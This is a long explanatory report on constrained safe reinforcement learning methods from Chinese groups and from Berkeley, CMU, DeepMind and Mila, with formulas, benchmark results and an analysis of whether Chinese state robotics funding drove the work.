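Exact penalties are a standard tool in optimization, and Zhang and colleagues say their method, P3O, was the first to apply one to this problem. The closest earlier method, interior-point policy optimization, uses a penalty that becomes infinite at the limit, so it must start from a policy that is already safe. P3O can start from an unsafe one, and it has found users despite weak results in OmniSafe's benchmarks. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) trains a humanoid robot to walk with a version of P3O that gives each safety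 and physical limit its own penalty weight.

Linrui Zhang, the first author of P3O, was at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen and did the work as an intern at JD Explore Academy, a JD.com lab in Beijing. Zhang also co-wrote CUP, and CUP's first author, Long Yang, co-wrote P3O. The two mainland methods on OmniSafe's list are therefore closer to the work of one collaboration than of two independent groups.

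### Learning from a log

CUP and P3O both learn by running trial policies, which is harmless in a simulator but risky on a factory floor. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) studies how to learn only from a log of what earlier controllers did, some of it dangerous, without trying new actions.

An algorithm that learns only from a log of past behaviour estimates a value for every action, including actions that no controller ever took, and then prefers the action with the highest estimate. It therefore tends to prefer actions it has overrated, and it cannot discover the mistake by trying them. The usual remedy is to keep the new policy close to the logged behaviour. But if half of that behaviour is unsafe, a policy close to it will be unsafe too, and discarding the unsafe half also discards the behaviour that earned the most reward.

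Their algorithm, constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ), treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. For each state and action, it estimates the expected total reward from there on, $Q_r$, and the expected total cost, $Q_c$. It changes the standard procedure in three places.

1. It raises $Q_c$ for unfamiliar actions. Ordinary training minimizes the gap between $Q_c(s,a)$ and the logged cost plus the discounted estimate for the next step. CPQ subtracts $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}[Q_c(s,a)]$ from that error, where $\nu$ stands for the unfamiliar actions, and this pushes their estimated cost above the limit. A separate network, which learns to compress and reconstruct the logged actions, flags an action as unfamiliar when its compressed form is unusual.
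2. It ignores reward that lies beyond an unsafe action. The update for reward becomes $Q_r(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a')\le d\}\,Q_r(s',a')\big]$, where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
3. It chooses the policy that maximizes $\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s,a)\le d\}\,Q_r(s,a)\big]$, so unsafe actions earn nothing.

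Zero is the worst possible score only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. In a task with negative rewards, the same rule would make dangerous actions look attractive, so a user would first have to shift the rewards until none were negative.

The researchers tested CPQ on three simulated robots that hop, run and walk, with a limit on motor torque as a stand-in for wear. Each log held two million steps, half from a policy trained with CPO to respect the limit and half from an unrestricted PPO policy. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than two existing log-based algorithms with a Lagrangian penalty added. One of those two used separate multipliers for safety and for closeness to the log, which rose in turn and outweighed the reward. A third method, designed for constrained learning from logs, did not learn on any of the three robots. CPQ sometimes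 stayed further below the limit than necessary because its detector misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar.

CPQ is more original than CUP or P3O. Earlier methods were already pessimistic about actions missing from the logs, usually lowering their estimated reward. CPQ instead raises their estimated cost, so that one test, whether $Q_c$ is under the limit, screens out both unsafe actions and actions the logs don't cover. Xu and two colleagues developed it, with affiliations at Xidian University in Xi'an, JD.com's smart-city lab and Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. All three researchers also worked on DeepThermal, which applies learning from logs to combustion in thermal power stations, so they had an industrial reason to care about the problem.

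Work on the problem continues. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict actions from the events that preceded them, using learned estimates of reward and cost to guide the training. Two of the co-authors, Li Shen and Dacheng Tao, had worked on P3O. The method beat strong alternatives across 38 tasks and could follow a new cost limit without retraining. The theory covers only idealized problems in which an action's outcome is almost certain.

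### Planning inside a learned model

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, tackled the harder problem of keeping cost close to zero. Lagrangian methods either exceed such a low limit or meet it without completing the task, which Huang and colleagues attribute to errors in estimating long-run cost. They use a world model, a network that compresses what the robot sees into an internal state and predicts the next state, the reward and the cost for any action. The robot can try out a dangerous move in the model without making it.

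In one version of SafeDreamer, the robot plans at every step. It samples many sequences of actions and uses the model to predict each one's total reward and cost. If enough sequences stay under the cost limit, it ranks those by reward; otherwise, it ranks all of them by lowest cost. It then uses the average and spread of the best few sequences to sample the next batch. After several rounds, the robot draws a sequence from the final batch's distribution, carries out its first action, and plans again from scratch. This is slow, so a second version trains a policy in the background on imagined 15-step episodes, using a Lagrangian multiplier.

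The experiments used five tasks in which a simulated robot relied only on camera images. After two million training steps, across five runs, the background version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method with a world model, at 94.3% lower cost. The reward matters because a robot can also reach zero cost by standing still. Planning at every step worked better when obstacles moved, while the background version did better on a task where the robot had to push a box. The background version learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box to push faster, which the version that planned at every step missed because of its short planning horizon.

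SafeDreamer is built almost entirely from existing parts. Its world model is DreamerV3, its planning procedure dates from 2018, and its multiplier rule for planning is the 2020 Berkeley one, which borrows from engineers' controllers. LAMBDA had already put a Lagrangian method inside a world model. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, no earlier method had all the parts. SafeDreamer's contribution was to combine them and achieve near-zero safety cost from images. It still limits average cost, whereas Tsinghua's feasible actor-critic addresses constraints that must hold in every state. SafeDreamer's first author was a Beihang researcher visiting Peking University, and the paper lists both universities.

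### The shared test bed

Peking University's tools began with fixing OpenAI's Safety Gym, which connected Python to the MuJoCo physics simulator through a package that stopped receiving updates after 2021. For Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues rebuilt the environments to use MuJoCo directly, so researchers can install them with one command and write a new environment in about 100 lines of code.

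Safety-Gymnasium keeps Safety Gym's three robots and many of its obstacles, including zones to avoid, pillars, fragile vases, and objects that move on their own. It adds a racing car and a four-legged "ant", tasks in which several agents control different parts of one body, and more realistic camera images. In one set of new tasks, two robot hands throw and catch a ball, with a cost whenever certain finger joints bend beyond a set range. Another set rewards robots for running fast but imposes a cost when they exceed a speed limit.

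The same project includes SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms, each in a single file that can be read from top to bottom. Ji and colleagues compared these algorithms across 54 environments. They found that Lagrangian methods swung more around the limit than projection methods, and that the 2020 Berkeley controller damped the swings. They acknowledge that all the environments are simulated and that the results may not carry over to complex real systems.

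OmniSafe, from much the same team, has a different design. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OmniSafe*, point out that OpenAI's companion code covered only four algorithms, had not been updated since 2019, and depended on a version of TensorFlow that its makers had since retired. OmniSafe covers methods that learn from fresh episodes, stored episodes, a learned model, and fixed logs. Its main idea is a layer, called an adapter, between the algorithm and the simulated world. Some safe RL methods change the problem rather than the learning algorithm. Sauté RL, for instance, adds a record of the safety situation to the state. In OmniSafe, a researcher can switch to that formulation by swapping the adapter, without changing the rest of the code. The library can also run many copies of a simulation in parallel.

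Yaodong Yang and Jiaming Ji co-authored CUP, Safety-Gymnasium, OmniSafe and SafeDreamer. Yang is the corresponding author of all but CUP. Ji was at Zhejiang for CUP and at Peking for the other three. The tools have become part of how people in the field work. *SGPC* (2026), a method published in November, cites all four, and *CSPO* (2026) describes CUP's two steps among its comparison methods.

### From robots to chatbots

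In 2023 the Peking group applied the same mathematics to language models. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because an answer can be both helpful and harmful, such as a clear explanation of how to become a serial killer. They then trained one model to give each answer a reward for helpfulness and another to give it a cost, positive if the answer is harmful and negative if it is not. The chatbot maximizes its average reward while keeping its average cost below a set level, and a Lagrange multiplier rises and falls as it does for the robot. Three rounds of this training on Alpaca-7B, a small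 open model, cut the share of harmful answers to the test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labellers, and also made the answers more helpful. Combining reward and cost with a fixed weight gave worse results at all seven weights they tried. Earlier work had already used separate models for different qualities, but set the balance between them by hand. *Safe RLHF* added the limit on cost and a multiplier that finds the balance automatically.

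This is probably the group's most consequential idea, but it has the same weakness as earlier constrained RL. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to every prompt to be harmless. Because RL methods can't easily enforce that, they replaced it with a limit on average harm. A model can meet this limit and still give a few very bad answers, just as a robot can meet an average safety limit and still occasionally hit someone.

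Later work has focused on that gap and on the missing theory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) models a conversation as a CMDP with no fixed end, does not fit a reward model, and proves that its two algorithms converge to the best policy that meets the constraints. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to meet the constraints, including those run only to collect feedback.

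## How does the Chinese work compare with Berkeley, CMU, DeepMind and Mila?

Most of the Chinese algorithms modify methods from elsewhere, and the one they modify most often comes from the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), Google DeepMind and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, have also produced well-known work on constraints.

### Berkeley

The Lagrangian method raises its price only after the robot has exceeded the limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, not just the last one. Since nobody can measure a new policy's cost without running it, they proved a bound that needs only episodes from the current policy $\pi$:

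$$J_c(\pi')\le J_c(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\;a\sim\pi'}\Big[A_c(s,a)+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\pi',\pi)[s]\Big]$$

The cost advantage $A_c$ predicts how the total cost will change. The other term bounds the error in that prediction, which arises because the new policy visits different states. This bound grows with $D_{TV}$, the difference between the two policies' action probabilities in a state, and with $\epsilon_c$, the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state.

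Used directly, the bound gives an update that charges for every departure from the current policy. Achiam and colleagues wrote that update down and set it aside, because with a discount factor near 1 the charges are so steep that training would crawl. In 2022 the Chinese algorithm CUP used nearly the same two expressions, one for its improvement step and one for its repair step. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) drops the charges and caps the size of the step at $\delta$:

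$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average cost and its reward and cost advantages.
2. Replace the predicted reward and cost with straight-line approximations, with slopes $g$ and $b$, and the KL term with a quadratic one built on a matrix $H$.
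3. Solve the simplified problem. The change in the network's parameters is $\frac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g-\nu b)$, where $\nu$ is the price of cost and $\lambda$ sets the length of the step. With one limit, a formula gives both numbers.
4. Test the proposed change on the recorded episodes and shrink it until it satisfies the constraints there.
5. If no permitted step can meet the limit, ignore reward and take the step that lowers cost fastest.

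Suppose the factory robot uses the forbidden lane in 40% of episodes, at an average cost of 22, and one step can shift that share by at most ten points. CPO moves it to 50%, where the cost reaches the limit of 25. If the robot had drifted to 70%, a full step would only bring it down to 60% and a cost of 28, so CPO would take that step regardless of its effect on the reward. CPO computes the Lagrange multiplier afresh in each round, whereas the Lagrangian method carries it over from one round to the next.

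Achiam and colleagues also proved that the cost after an update is at most $d+\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c/(1-\gamma)^2$, but this bound can be loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_c$. If $\epsilon_c$ is 0.1 and the limit $d$ is 25, the bound allows a discounted cost of 165, although a robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever reaches only 100.

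The experiments were more persuasive. On circle-running and apple-collecting tasks like those later used to test P3O, CPO kept the cost close to the limit. A Lagrangian baseline overshot it, for instance when a four-legged robot learned to run and the Lagrange multiplier could not adjust quickly enough. Fixed penalties did worse. On the circle task with the four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to very large costs, and with a penalty of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. In most of these tests, CPO got some help from an extra cost based on a learned prediction of danger.

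CPO's lead did not last. In OpenAI's 2019 comparison, which Achiam co-wrote, simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, therefore went back to the simpler method and repaired its price rule. That rule adds up past overshoot, which engineers call integral control. They added a proportional term for the present overshoot and a derivative term for its rise since the last round:

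$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,(J_c-d)+K_I\,I+K_D\max(0,\,J_c-J_c^{\text{prev}})\big)$$

Here $I$ is the running total of overshoot, and the three constants set the strength of each term. Suppose the robot's cost jumps from 25 to 40 while the price is zero. With $K_I=0.002$ and $K_P=K_D=0.005$, the price reaches 0.18 in the first round, which is enough to make the robot change its route. The integral term alone would take five rounds to do this. The toy robot would still flip between its two routes, but a neural network changes gradually enough for the extra terms to damp the swings.

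In Stooke and colleagues' tests on four Safety Gym tasks, the proportional term reduced total violations over training at every integral strength below 0.1. A very strong integral term also stopped the oscillation by itself, but then the Lagrange multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Later evidence is mixed. The controller damped oscillation in Peking's benchmark, while *Saute RL* (2022), from Huawei's lab in Britain, reports no significant difference from a plain Lagrangian method even after considerable tuning.

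*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a project of Berkeley with Stanford and Google, trains two policies instead of combining reward and safety in one score. One policy is only for earning reward, and the other is only for getting out of danger. A separate network estimates the probability that a proposed action will lead to a violation. If that probability is below a threshold, the robot takes the action proposed by the first policy. If it is above the threshold, the recovery policy takes over.

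The risk network needs examples of violations, so people first record a log of themselves steering the robot towards obstacles under supervision. When the recovery policy intervenes, the training data pair the outcome with the action that the first policy proposed. Without this relabelling the robot rarely succeeded, because the first policy never learned where its proposals led.

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL beat the next best method by a factor of 2 to 20 across six simulated tasks. They also ran it on a physical surgical robot, which used camera images to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. There it scored about three times as high as the next best method, over three runs. In most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the method had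 usually detected the danger but failed to avoid it. The method has no formal guarantee.

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded in 2016, studies machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour, whereas constrained RL needs somebody to write down the cost and the limit first.

### Carnegie Mellon

CMU has two main lines of constrained RL. The first belongs to Ding Zhao's group. Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, blamed the instability of Lagrangian training on two things that move at once, the price and the network. Their algorithm, CVPO, separates them. It first works out, without the network, how often the robot ought to take each action $a$ in a state $s$:

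$$q(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\Big)$$

$Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the expected total reward and cost after the action, and $\eta$ controls how far the new behaviour may differ from the old. If the factory robot now picks its two routes equally often and $\eta$ is 1, setting $\lambda$ to 0.10 raises its use of the lane to 73%, and setting it to 0.20 cuts it to 12%. CVPO finds $\lambda$ and $\eta$ together by minimizing a bowl-shaped function, which in most cases has a single lowest point, so $\lambda$ does not oscillate. In a second step, the network learns to imitate $q$, with a limit on how much it may change.

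CVPO needs far fewer trial runs because it can reuse stored experience. On five simulated tasks, it earned the same reward as the baselines with 100 to 1,000 times fewer violations. Some of that gap comes from reusing data, so Lagrangian methods that also reuse data are the fairer comparison. CVPO stayed closer to the limit than those methods did. Liu and colleagues went too far in concluding that it satisfies the constraint in each state, and not only on average. Their evidence was that three quarters of the measured costs fell below the limit, so up to a quarter could have exceeded it.

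The second line of work comes from Changliu Liu's laboratory in the Robotics Institute, which studies state-wise constraints. A separate limit for every moment of an episode makes the problem too large to solve, so Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, limited the highest cost in the episode instead. Their algorithm, SCPO, tracks the highest cost so far and counts only increases in it. If the costs in four steps are 0, 3, 1 and 5, the increases are 0, 3, 0 and 2, which add up to the maximum, 5. This turns the maximum into a sum, which methods such as CPO can limit.

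With the limit set to zero, SCPO brought the rate of unsafe steps close to zero on simulated robots, while the seven safe RL methods it was compared with did not. Its guarantee still concerns an average, this time of each episode's highest cost, so a limit above zero can still permit rare but serious violations. The earlier robot that hits a person in one episode out of 100 also has an average maximum of 20. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that violations remain possible. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims for a limit that holds with high probability. In a test with one moving hazard, both methods reached an average cost of zero to four decimal places, but the newer one earned a reward of 2.40, compared with 1.46 for SCPO and 2.42 for an unconstrained policy.

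The same laboratory built a benchmark, *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which runs eight algorithms on the same underlying learner so that differences in results come from the safety component. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall but gave up reward on complex robots, where CPO and its relatives kept the reward but broke the safety limit. Methods that correct each action worked only on simple robots. GUARD builds partly on SafeRL-Kit, whose first author also wrote P3O at Tsinghua, and two of GUARD's eight algorithms come from Tsinghua groups.

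CMU's most widely used contribution may be its datasets for learning from logs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a joint project with Google DeepMind, released more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 tasks. They trained policies under many different cost limits and thinned out near-duplicates so each log covers a wide range of rewards and costs. Filters can make a log harder to learn from by deleting its best safe episodes or relabelling dangerous ones as safe. Of the 38 tasks, 21 use SafetyGymnasium environments, and three of the six algorithm families in the accompanying library trace to the 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues that introduced CPQ. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) already calls the collection "well-established".

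### DeepMind

In 2018 DeepMind researchers published two ways to keep an agent safe while it learns. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, with a lead author at both the Technion and DeepMind, had systems such as data-centre cooling in mind, where a temperature must never pass its threshold. They added a safety layer to the end of the policy network. It predicts each safety signal one step ahead with a simple model, $\bar c(s')\approx\bar c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a$, where a neural network supplies the sensitivities $g(s)$. If the prediction exceeds the limit $C$, the layer makes the smallest change to the proposed action $\mu$ that brings it back:

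$$a^{*}=\mu-\lambda^{*}g,\qquad \lambda^{*}=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{g^{\top}\mu+\bar c-C}{g^{\top}g}\Big)$$

Suppose the signal is 0.7, its limit is 1, the policy proposes an action of 0.8, and the sensitivity is 0.5. The predicted signal is then 1.1. The formula gives $\lambda^{*}=0.4$, so the layer lowers the action to 0.6, which brings the prediction down to exactly 1. The calculation takes three lines of code, but it assumes that only one constraint matters at a time and that a single action can prevent the danger.

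Dalal and colleagues reported zero violations during training in simulation. That count excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions used to teach the model how actions affect the constraints, which ended whenever a violation occurred. An operator could skip that stage by using years of existing logs, which a new robot would not have. In GUARD's tests, the linear model was effective on a drone and a simple arm but poor on a four-legged robot, whose motion is far less regular.

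Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed an idea that control engineers use to prove that a system is stable. They assign each state a number $L(s)$, a budget for all future cost from there, and accept only policies that stay within it:

$$c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(s')\big]\le L(s)\ \text{ in every state},\qquad L(s_0)\le d$$

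Applying the first inequality at each later state shows that the total cost from the starting state $s_0$ is at most $L(s_0)$, which is within the limit. A good budget is hard to find. Chow and colleagues start from a policy already known to be safe and use a linear program to distribute its unused allowance among the states. If the robot's safe route costs 10 and the limit is 25, there are 15 units to distribute, and the robot has more freedom in states that receive more of them.

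When the transition probabilities are known, every policy the method returns is safe. For larger problems, neural networks have to estimate the budget, so the proof no longer applies exactly. The first tests used a two-dimensional planning problem, and *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extended the approach to robots, in simulation and in a real indoor navigation task. Stooke and colleagues judged the method harder to implement than Lagrangian methods, with mixed gains over them. Still, *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) lists recent applications to quadrotors and power microgrids.

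### Mila

At Mila, interest in constraints began with the work of writing reward functions. An engineer who wants a particular behaviour has to express it as a reward, train an agent, check the result and try again. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) proposed stating unwanted behaviours as constraints and using Lagrangian multipliers to find the weights. If each step that breaks a rule has a cost of 1, the average cost is the share of steps that break it. A game designer can then ask for a character that runs out of energy in fewer than 1% of steps, which is much easier to think about than a penalty of 0.3. The experiments covered movement tasks for video-game characters.

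The idea also applies outside safety, although *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the thesis that reprints the work, notes that constrained RL "has almost exclusively been used for safe RL".

*Position* (2025), by other Mila researchers, extends the case to deep learning in general, arguing that developers should replace fixed penalties with explicit constraints. The factory robot, for example, does best within its limit by mixing its routes evenly, and no fixed penalty reliably produces that mixture.

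### What the four work on now

By 2025 the four were working on different problems. Russell's centre at Berkeley was still studying assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goal it has to infer. Changliu Liu's laboratory at CMU had turned to the safety of humanoid robots. Google DeepMind focused much of its safety research on language models, and for robots it released tests of whether the controlling model recognizes dangerous instructions. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, started the nonprofit LawZero to build AI systems without goals of their own, while his colleagues continued to work on constrained deep learning.

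Work on constraints in 2026 draws on both Chinese and Western research. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds constraints to GRPO, a training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It cites Mila's paper on behaviour specification and two Peking projects, *Safe RLHF* and SafeVLA, the second of which applies safe RL to models that turn images and instructions into robot actions.

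### Side by side

The table compares the main constrained RL work of the four with that of the Chinese groups.

| | Berkeley | CMU | DeepMind | Mila | Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First methods | CPO | CVPO | Safety layer; Lyapunov budgets | Constraints in place of reward design | CPQ; Safe RLHF |
| Refinements | PID Lagrangian; Recovery RL | SCPO, from CPO | Lyapunov method for robots | Lagrangian method with several rules | CUP; P3O; SafeDreamer |
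| Tools | Code for single methods | GUARD; offline datasets and library | Partner in CMU's datasets | Cooper, a library for constrained deep learning | Safety-Gymnasium; SafePO; OmniSafe |
| Theory | Bound on cost after each update | Price from a convex problem; bound on the average highest cost | Safety proof when the transitions are known | Not the main aim | Exact-penalty proof for P3O; loose bound for CUP |
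| Real-robot tests | Surgical robot | Simulation | Indoor navigation robot | Video-game simulation | Simulation; related work on power stations |
| Language-model safety | Not through constrained RL | Not through constrained RL | Not through constrained RL | General case for constraints | Safe RLHF |

Western work on constrained safe RL also came from outside these four institutions. ETH Zurich produced the world-model method LAMBDA, Princeton produced projection-based CPO, and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania helped prove that finding the right Lagrange multiplier solves the constrained problem.

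Most work in the field since 2018 refines earlier methods, in China and elsewhere. The Chinese work can reasonably be read as extending Western ideas. CUP reworks an update that Achiam and colleagues had discarded, SafeDreamer plans with the PID rule for updating the Lagrange multiplier, and even Safe RLHF, the most original of the Chinese applications, relies on an ordinary Lagrange multiplier. Work from elsewhere builds on existing ideas almost as much. SCPO is largely CPO with a different cost function, and the PID method adds two textbook terms to an old update.

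Researchers outside China also build on Chinese work. CMU's offline datasets rely on SafetyGymnasium tasks, and its library relies on algorithms by Xu and colleagues. The Mila position paper cites Safe RLHF. Changliu Liu also co-wrote a 2022 paper with the Tsinghua researchers who developed feasible actor-critic.

The other reading, that China now sustains the field, is therefore partly right. It holds for general-purpose simulators and libraries and for the link to chatbots. It doesn't hold for learning from logs, where the standard datasets are American, or for state-wise constraints, where CMU has been at least as active as Tsinghua. It also doesn't hold for real machines, where Berkeley's surgical robot and DeepMind's indoor navigation are the clearest tests among these projects. Even the strongest part of the claim rests on few people. Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues, lists ten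 authors, all affiliated with Peking University's Institute for AI, just as GUARD lists seven, all affiliated with CMU's Robotics Institute.

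## Did state funding for robotics and autonomous driving cause it?

Chinese groups tested most of their constrained RL algorithms on simulated robots, and the Chinese state has funded university work on robots and self-driving cars since at least 2008. The funding explanation is that this money, which pays for doctoral students, laboratories and joint projects with companies, draws researchers towards robots and vehicles. These machines can't learn by unlimited trial and error around people. They have limits on speed, distance and force, and a CMDP can express each limit as a cap on a cost. On this account, a country that spends heavily on robots will eventually produce a lot of constrained RL.

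Some of the work fits this account well. Wang, Wang and Cheng's *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a Chinese-language survey in the control journal *Acta Automatica Sinica*, starts from the problem that RL algorithms succeed in simulation but can't move straight to physical machines, where operators have to restrict random exploration. It lists driving, robots, industrial processes, power grids and medicine as uses, and describes SafeRL-Kit as the first benchmark of its kind for autonomous driving. Tsinghua's feasible actor-critic came from a group that works on self-driving vehicles.

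### What the state paid for

The earliest programme came from the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a main state funder of university research. In 2008 it opened a research plan on how computers process images, sound and language. One goal in the plan's *2008 Project Guide* was a driverless test vehicle that could perceive natural surroundings and decide how to act. The *2014 Project Guide* reports that NSFC had funded 84 projects under the plan, and lists driverless vehicles as one of three priorities for the next round. NSFC also started a driverless-car contest, the Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge. Xi'an Jiaotong University's car "Pioneer" won the 13th edition in November 2023, according to the university's *XJTU's unmanned intelligent vehicle wins championship* (2023).

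In July 2016 NSFC opened a second plan, for robots that work alongside people. Its *2016 Project Guide* lists manufacturing, medical rehabilitation and defence as the sources of demand, and sets three core questions: how robots with soft and rigid parts move, how robots perceive people and their surroundings, and how groups of robots cooperate. A national AI plan from May 2016, which Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (2022), had already promoted self-driving cars and robots.

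The best-known document is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council released on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives figures of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, but these are targets for the size of the core AI industry, not research grants. The plan also sets research priorities, and it lists autonomous unmanned systems among the basic theories, the key technologies and the platforms that China should build. It mentions deep reinforcement learning, which the translation renders as "deep intensive learning", once, in a list of about nine kinds of machine learning. A later funding scheme, described in the *2020 Project Guide* for the New Generation AI major project, made autonomous systems one of its five directions.

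Funding specifically for robots is easier to find in the National Key R&D Program, which the Ministry of Science and Technology ran. Its special project on intelligent robots published an applicant guide with each call for proposals. The amounts below come from the guides for the 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2023 calls and for a separate directed call in 2019.

| Call | Public money | Planned scale |
|---|---|---|
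| 2017 | about 600 million yuan | 42 projects |
| 2019 | about 400 million yuan | at least 33 projects |
| 2019, directed | 50 million yuan | 1 task |
| 2022 | 315 million yuan | 25 tasks |
| 2023 | 329 million yuan | 30 tasks |

These five calls add up to about 1.7 billion yuan, or roughly $245 million at the 2022 exchange rate. The true total is higher, because there were calls in other years and companies had to add their own money. In 2017, for example, a demonstration project needed at least two yuan of matching funds for every public yuan.

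The state did fund robotics and autonomous driving, and much of that funding came before the burst of Chinese safe reinforcement learning methods that began around 2021. What the funding produced is a separate question.

### Gearboxes and collision sensors

The 2017 guide lists 42 topics. Five are basic research, and companies or hospitals had to lead 35. One topic required a team to produce precision gearboxes at a rate of 50,000 a year and sell 100,000 of them. Others covered robots for eye surgery, steelmaking, furniture painting and the inspection of nuclear power stations. The topic closest to reinforcement learning was how a robot might acquire skills through imitation and "autonomous learning", and required tests in at least five kinds of setting. Neither the 2017 guide nor the main 2019 one mentions reinforcement learning.

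Both guides mention safety, but in a different sense from constrained reinforcement learning. A 2019 topic on safe robot control called for a camera system that detects, within half a second, a person entering the robot's workspace, and for an electronic skin that feels a touch of half a newton within a millisecond. In a factory, an engineer can use a sensor and a rule to stop a robot arm before it hits someone, without a cost function or a Lagrange multiplier.

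This is the weakest step in the funding explanation. Robots need safety limits, but there are many ways to impose them, and the programmes paid mostly for methods other than constrained RL. The draft *2024 Project Guide* is a closer match, as it includes a topic on safe, trustworthy and generalisable methods for groups of robots to explore unknown terrain, but CUP, P3O, Safety-Gymnasium and Safe RLHF already existed by then.

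NSFC's funding for car research shows the same pattern. In a Chinese-language paper on connected vehicles, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2021) summarise a project at Beihang University and the carmaker Changan, funded jointly by NSFC and the Chinese car industry. The project covered safe-driving decisions for several vehicles at once, and how danger between vehicles develops when their measured positions are slightly wrong. Its results were used in test zones for connected cars. The state therefore helped fund driving-safety research at a university that later contributed to SafeDreamer, but the project summary describes communication networks, positioning and traffic analysis, not RL.

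### What a funding note can prove

If robot and vehicle programmes caused the Chinese work, the papers should acknowledge them. The table lists two safe RL publications alongside the connected-vehicle project, with years taken from the grant numbers.

| Publication | Funders named | Year of grant | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniSafe, by Ji and colleagues | NSFC; Beijing's science and technology commission; a young-scientist scheme of the China Association for Science and Technology | 2023; 2023; 2022 | Standard tools for research on AI safety |
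| Safe RL survey, by Wang and colleagues | NSFC (two grants); Jiangsu Province's key R&D programme | 2019 and 2021; 2022 | A review of methods that keep RL safe enough for real machines |
| Connected vehicles, by Wang, Lu and colleagues | NSFC and the car industry's joint fund | 2015 | Safer and more efficient connected traffic |

Only the third note lists a funder with an obvious interest in vehicles, and the other two mostly list general sources of money. NSFC funds research in every natural science, and the two safe RL publications appear to draw on its general programme, where researchers propose their own topics. A general-programme award is typically around half a million yuan over four years, while the average project in the 2017 robot call received 14 million. The young-scientist scheme supports the researcher more than a particular project.

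OmniSafe's NSFC grant also almost certainly came too late to pay for the first version of the library. The second and third digits of an NSFC grant number give the year of approval, so the number on the paper, 62376013, indicates 2023. NSFC normally announces its main awards in August, and Ji and colleagues first submitted the paper in May of that year. They most likely added the grant to the acknowledgements while revising the paper, which appeared in September 2024.

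Even when the dates fit, a grant number is weak evidence that the grant shaped the topic. Researchers usually list every grant that was open while they worked, including ones they won for something else. Where applicants choose the subject, a group can also win a grant for safe RL because it already works on safe RL. Nor does the absence of robot programmes from the acknowledgements prove that they had no influence. A student might learn control on a state-funded robot, then write a simulation paper two years later that acknowledges no funder.

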